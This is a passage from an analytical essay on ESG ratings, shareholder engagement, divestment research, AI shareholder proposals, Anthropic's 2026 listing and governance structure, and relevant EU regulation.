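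On the agency's scale, unlike the Australian one, lower scores are better. Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025) puts high risk at 30 to 39.99 points, above medium and below severe. The score measures unmanaged risk. For each material issue, the agency estimates how exposed a company is, how much of that risk any company in its line of business could manage, and how much of the manageable part this company does manage. Suppose a company has 10 points of exposure on some issue, of which 70 percent, or 7 points, is manageable. If the company manages 80 percent of those 7 points, it removes 5.6 and keeps 4.4. Even a company that managed all 7 would keep 3. For large and medium-sized companies, the agency adds up the results for all the issues.

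A high score can therefore come from a dangerous line of business, poor management or both, so Anthropic's "high risk" rating does not by itself show that the company is careless with AI. Lupu calls the rating unsurprising, because AI developers face more complex risks than ordinary software companies. Lupu also credits Anthropic with a policy for scaling up its models responsibly, a board committee on safety and risk, and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

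The criticism of Anthropic's management is mostly about disclosure. Lupu finds that the company discloses meaningful information on safety, privacy and cybersecurity, but less on conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. The conflicts of interest could be large, because Anthropic has promised to spend $819 billion on computing power, and Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of this involves suppliers with AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Some of these competitors are also investors in Anthropic. Lupu thinks business ethics may be Anthropic's most important ESG issue in the long run.

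### Risk to investors and harm to others

Sustainalytics' rating estimates the risk that ESG issues will reduce a company's enterprise value, which is roughly what the whole business is worth. Harm to other people counts to the extent that it is likely to cost the company money. This is why Sustainalytics gives so much attention to Anthropic's supply contracts, which an auditor working from the company's ethical principles would be unlikely to examine first.

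A risk to the public is often a risk to shareholders too. Lupu mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in September 2026 into possible dangers from Claude, and such an investigation can quickly become a concern for shareholders. But the interests of shareholders and the public can also differ. Sustainalytics' report on trust describes how a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model worldwide within days of launch, and treats this as a lesson about regulatory risk. If the model was dangerous, the withdrawal hurt Anthropic's business but benefited everyone else.

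Another assessment from the same month, *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026), starts with society. It presents an analysis by Caldecott and Jakob Thomä based on 45 "boundaries", thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. They find that Anthropic's business directly touches 20 of them. It may ease the pressure on 4 and add to it on 8, and the evidence on the other 8 is mixed.

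An investor who cared only about returns would see several of the examples differently. AI agents that replace workers faster than they can find new jobs could be very profitable. Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance protects civil liberties but may lose it customers. The financing ties with suppliers also appear here, this time because losses could spread through the financial system. Caldecott and Thomä also found no figures for the company's energy use, water use or emissions, although a gas-powered site reportedly planned for it could emit about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

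Their count gives a boundary on biological weapons the same weight as any other, a weakness it shares with the ten governance indicators. But they are clearer than most about what they are measuring. Their scenarios use separate scales for the risk to AI investments and the risk of harm to society, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other. An investor who wants to use ESG analysis as an ethics audit needs the second scale, but the Sustainalytics rating provides only the first.

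Anthropic is also easy to rate in one respect, because nobody could overlook its AI, but the Turku authors had ordinary companies in mind as well. Sustainalytics chooses the material issues for each line of business in advance, and an issue outside that list normally enters a company's rating only after a serious controversy. The late awareness that the interviewees complained about is therefore part of the method. Unless the agency already treated privacy or product safety as material for retailers, the department stores' cameras would affect the chain's rating only after the wrongful accusations had become a scandal.

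## Does investor pressure change what companies do with AI?

A low ESG score has no effect on a company's AI until an investor acts on it by excluding the company from a portfolio, allowing for the risk in the financial analysis, or pressing for change as a shareholder. Little research yet shows whether any of these methods works for AI. Economists have studied exclusion and shareholder pressure on other issues, and their results suggest that talking to companies has more effect than selling their shares.

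### Engagement and divestment

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active Ownership*, analysed the records of one large institutional investor that pressed US companies on ESG issues between 1999 and 2009. The records cover 2,152 sequences of engagement at 613 companies. A sequence counts as a success if the company made the changes the investor proposed. Karakaş (2015), summarising the study, puts the success rate at 18 percent. The rate was 24 percent for corporate governance but only 13 percent for environmental and social issues, or about 160 successes on those issues in eleven years. A success took nearly a year and a half on average.

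The engagements don't seem to have lowered the investor's returns. In the year after the first contact, shares in the companies did 2.3 percent better than those of companies of similar size. The gain was 7.1 percent where the engagement succeeded, and there was no reaction where it failed. It's harder to say how much the investor caused, because some companies might have made the changes anyway, and managers may have agreed most readily to changes they already expected to be profitable.

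Several of these findings probably carry over to AI. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change, which describes technology companies with millions of customers fairly well. On environmental and social issues, it also helped if investors worked together. But the investor in the study tended to approach companies that were performing poorly, and the managers of a highly profitable AI company may feel less need to listen. An investor also has to know what to ask for and be able to check whether the company has done it. It is easy to check whether a company has appointed an independent chair, but few shareholders could tell whether it has made a recommendation algorithm less manipulative.

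Divestment, or selling the shares, seems to achieve much less, though it looks more forceful. The company loses no money, because another investor buys the shares, and that investor probably cares less about the issue than the seller did. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering the share price. If the price falls far enough, the company has to offer higher returns to attract capital, and some of its projects stop being worthwhile.

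Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate the size of this effect from three numbers: the share of US stock market wealth that socially conscious investors hold (less than 2 percent), the share of companies they avoid (about a quarter), and the correlation between the returns of those companies and those of the rest of the market. The correlation is very high, so other investors readily buy what socially conscious investors sell. The cost of capital rises by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year on a billion-dollar project. Socially conscious investors would have to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on share prices when companies joined or left a large social index because their ESG status had changed.

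The estimate isn't specific to AI. Shares in AI companies may be harder to replace in a portfolio than the average "dirty" share, which would make divestment more powerful. But the effect would have to be enormously larger before a company noticed it. Many ESG funds would also have a lot to sell. Ellmen (2026) explains in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that they have built up large technology holdings since the early 2000s, when the industry seemed to pose few ESG problems.

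### Votes on AI

Much of investors' engagement with companies happens in private, but votes on shareholder proposals are public. A proposal typically asks the board to publish a report or change a policy. In the United States, most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it.

Shareholder proposals on AI have not come close to winning a majority. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports figures from ISS, which advises investors on how to vote. By 30 June 2026, shareholders had filed 18 AI proposals at major US companies, and 13 had reached a ballot. Average support was 7.8 percent, down from 10.4 percent a year earlier. Support has also fallen at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which receive most of these proposals. Average support there was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big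 Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a rival adviser.

The raw results for Alphabet and Meta understate outside investors' support, because the companies' founders hold special shares with ten votes each. The founders control 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta. The last column of this table shows estimated support among the other shareholders, assuming the founders voted against every proposal and all shareholders voted. Amazon has no such shares, so its figure stays the same.

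| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support in 2026 | Estimated support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on data centres, AI and climate goals | 18.4% | 18% |
| Alphabet | Similar report | 7.4% | 16% |
| Meta | Similar report | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | Report on the ethics of the data used for AI | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta | Same report | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |

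Excluding the founders' votes, support for the proposals on AI's climate effects was no higher at Amazon than at Meta, although the full count showed far more support at Amazon. More than four in five outside shareholders did not support the proposals. The companies had recommended voting against them. According to Insurance Journal (2026), all three companies argued that they already made relevant climate disclosures.

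Investors were especially reluctant to tell boards how to organise their oversight of AI. At Amazon, a proposal for an AI advisory council to represent workers received 0.001 percent of the vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors won't overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. This reluctance is a difficulty for the Turku authors' argument, because they wanted investors to examine these company-wide processes. But an investor who votes against a rigid proposal might still raise the processes in a meeting with management.

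Support for environmental and social proposals in general has fallen for five years. Mishra's possible reasons include more prescriptive proposals, better disclosure by large companies and some investors' fear of a political backlash. AI proposals can do much better than they did in 2026. A proposal about AI training data at Microsoft once received 36.19 percent of the vote, according to *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, an entry in a database run by PRI, a network of responsible investors. GeekWire reports that two human rights proposals won more than a quarter of the votes at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, after protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. All six outside proposals at that meeting failed.

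Getting a proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. In late 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

### Promises to disclose

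A proposal can succeed without a vote if the company offers enough for the shareholder to withdraw it. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents responsible investors, withdrew a proposal at the health insurer UnitedHealth after the company agreed to report on its use of AI. The report was to cover the company's ethical guidelines, governance, limits on AI and ways for people to complain.

This is a real concession, made without the publicity of a contested vote, but UnitedHealth agreed only to describe its use of AI, not to change it. A patient whose claim an algorithm wrongly rejects would benefit only if the report led the company to fix a weakness or gave investors and regulators grounds to demand a fix.

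Such agreements may be getting rarer. Shareholders withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, compared with 132 a year earlier. They also filed far fewer, but the share withdrawn still fell from about 27 to 20 percent. Mishra thinks companies are less willing to negotiate because they expect little support for the proposals. But some investors seem to have moved their negotiations out of public view, so the figures could miss some successes. Neither ISS nor Glass Lewis describes a company that changed how it used AI because of a 2026 proposal.

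### What large investors say they expect

Large investors have told companies what they want. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* describes a coalition for ethical AI whose members managed more than $8.5 trillion as of February 2024. Many institutions ask companies to follow international frameworks such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Investors now have more to work with than in 2021, when the interviewee complained that they had no standard.

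But the $8.5 trillion is everything the members manage, and signing a statement doesn't commit them to selling shares or voting against a board. How companies have responded is a better test. Svystunova, who heads social research at the asset manager Amundi, finds that many companies now have ethical AI principles but disclose little about practical controls, and that the gap between commitments and implementation is widening. Companies that disclose little may still have controls, but investors can't tell which ones do.

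Amundi recommends that investors look for evidence of meaningful human oversight, continued monitoring after a system goes into use, and a way for people to seek a remedy. These are closer than a list of principles to what an auditor would check. Svystunova also argues that much of the social risk in investors' portfolios lies with companies that use AI in ordinary work and services, rather than those that develop it. Shareholder proposals rarely reach such companies. Of the 2026 proposals on companies' use of AI, Glass Lewis found only two outside technology and closely related businesses, at the retailer Walmart and the utility Southern Company. A bank with a biased lending model, the kind of company the Turku authors had in mind, is unlikely to face a vote about it.

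### What investors worry about now

Investors now pay much more attention to AI than the interviewees described in 2021. Capital Group, a large asset manager, surveys professional investors about ESG every year. Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026) reports that two thirds of respondents to the November 2026 survey named the AI boom's environmental consequences as the most significant near-term ESG risk. Earlier editions asked only about AI-related risks, so the respondents may have been comparing AI's environmental effects with its other effects rather than with all ESG issues.

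Environmental concerns haven't always come first. Carvill reports in *Capital Group finds increased AI adoption around ESG, but investors still wary* that data protection and privacy led the new risks from AI in an earlier edition of the Capital Group study, followed by energy consumption and labour rights. Concern about water has also risen fast, with more than 40 percent of respondents picking it as a leading risk in Capital Group's *ESG Global Study 2025* (2025), up from 18 percent the year before.

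Many investors worry about AI's social effects. In Capital Group's *ESG Global Study 2026* (2026), which covers 600 investors in 25 countries and regions, 63 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The investors surveyed also expected AI to harm privacy and cybersecurity over the next five years, according to Sustainability Online's *Energy transition seen as the leading sustainable opportunity by investors* (2026). But 83 percent expected it to help productivity, so many of those concerned about jobs also expected this benefit.

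The growing concern about the environment fits the interviewees' view that investors react to problems once they become public. Ellmen cites polls in which the share of Americans who would support a data centre in their community fell from 43 percent in August 2025 to 15 percent a year later. More than 500 US municipalities have blocked or restricted construction. In the materiality framework, the loss of public support is a stakeholder response and the restrictions that followed are a regulatory one. Together they give investors a financial reason to ask about electricity and water use.

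Electricity and water use are also among the easiest effects of AI to measure. Investors could become very good at questioning companies about data centres but leave the interviewees' main worries, such as biased decisions and the misuse of personal data, largely unexamined. The votes at Alphabet and Meta suggest that this hasn't quite happened, since the proposal on training data won more support than the one on climate.

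### Anthropic's listing

In most of these cases, shareholders could vote but chose not to. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a test of what happens when shareholders' votes can't decide anything.

Investors had several warnings about Anthropic before its stock market listing. Sustainalytics had rated the company's ESG risk as high. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the listing and then urged caution in a letter to prospective investors. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reported further concerns the day before the planned listing. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that the company is relying on gas to power its new data centres and says little about the effect on the climate. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic’s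 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus. The listing went ahead anyway, and Radar Digital (2026), in *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts*, describes it as a record.

Hawthorne (2026), in *Anthropic*, explains who controls the company. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets its five trustees elect four of the seven directors and remove them without giving a reason. The trustees own no stock in the company. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on all general matters, and four of the seven founders can decide how to cast them. The Class A and Class F shares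 together elect the other three directors, so the founders effectively choose them. If every public shareholder voted for a report on Anthropic's use of gas and the founders voted against it, the proposal would get 49.9 percent and fail.

Anthropic's reason is that shareholders might push it in the wrong direction. It is a public benefit corporation, so alongside making a profit it has a stated social purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders say neither a takeover bid nor a majority of public shareholders should be able to put commercial success ahead of that purpose. The trustees take no share of the profits, which should make it easier for them to accept costly safety measures.

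Investors may object that they carry much of the financial risk but have almost no say. Hawthorne adds that the company's public purpose may limit their returns, and that the structure exempts Anthropic from certain Nasdaq rules. Investors have objected to founder control at Alphabet and Meta, where about two thirds of outside shareholders voted in 2026 to give every share equal voting power, by the same estimate as in the table.

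The founders' argument is a serious challenge to the Turku proposal, which relies on shareholders to make companies more responsible. Shareholders who care mainly about returns could just as well press an AI company to release a risky model sooner, and Anthropic's structure would protect it from them. But the same structure protects the company from shareholders who think it has broken its own principles. If the trustees and founders judge badly, those shareholders can complain or sell, and Berk and van Binsbergen's results suggest that selling would achieve little.

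Buying shares for ethical reasons has similar limits. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for 250,000 Anthropic shares because they approved of its mission. According to Ellmen, the price has since risen 50-fold. But the purchase probably didn't affect what Anthropic could afford to do, since many others were eager to invest. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that money makes the most difference when it funds something useful that ordinary investors would reject.

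Investors may have more influence when Anthropic needs new money. Radar Digital puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion through 2045, and fund managers expect the company's debt to be rated below investment grade. Lenders can demand conditions before they lend, whatever the company's voting structure. But they mostly care about being repaid, so their conditions might have little to do with ethics.

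### What EU law adds

The AI Act and the EU's new sustainability reporting rules were proposals when the Turku paper appeared, and both have since become law. Mishra points out in a review of AI proposals that the AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if their AI affects the EU market or people there. It therefore matters to investors in US companies too.

The Act wasn't written mainly for investors, however. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for ranking job applicants, will have to document it for regulators and give instructions to the businesses that use it. A public database will list many of these systems. This should help with the supply-chain problem, because an investor can ask an employer whether it follows the vendor's instructions. But shareholders have no general right to see the technical documents. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally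 due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, is aimed more directly at investors. It requires companies to report both the sustainability risks to their finances and their effects on people and the environment. In principle, a bank would have to consider the harm a biased lending model does to customers even if it never costs the bank money. An ESG rating based on financial risk could leave that harm out.

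The directive's reporting standards cover topics such as climate, water, workers and consumers, but none is specifically about AI, so how much a company reports about its AI depends largely on its own judgment. A bank that considers its lending model immaterial may say almost nothing about it. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, so many smaller companies will not have to report. Investors can expect fairly detailed figures on emissions and water from the remaining companies, but may still have to ask them whether their AI systems are fair.
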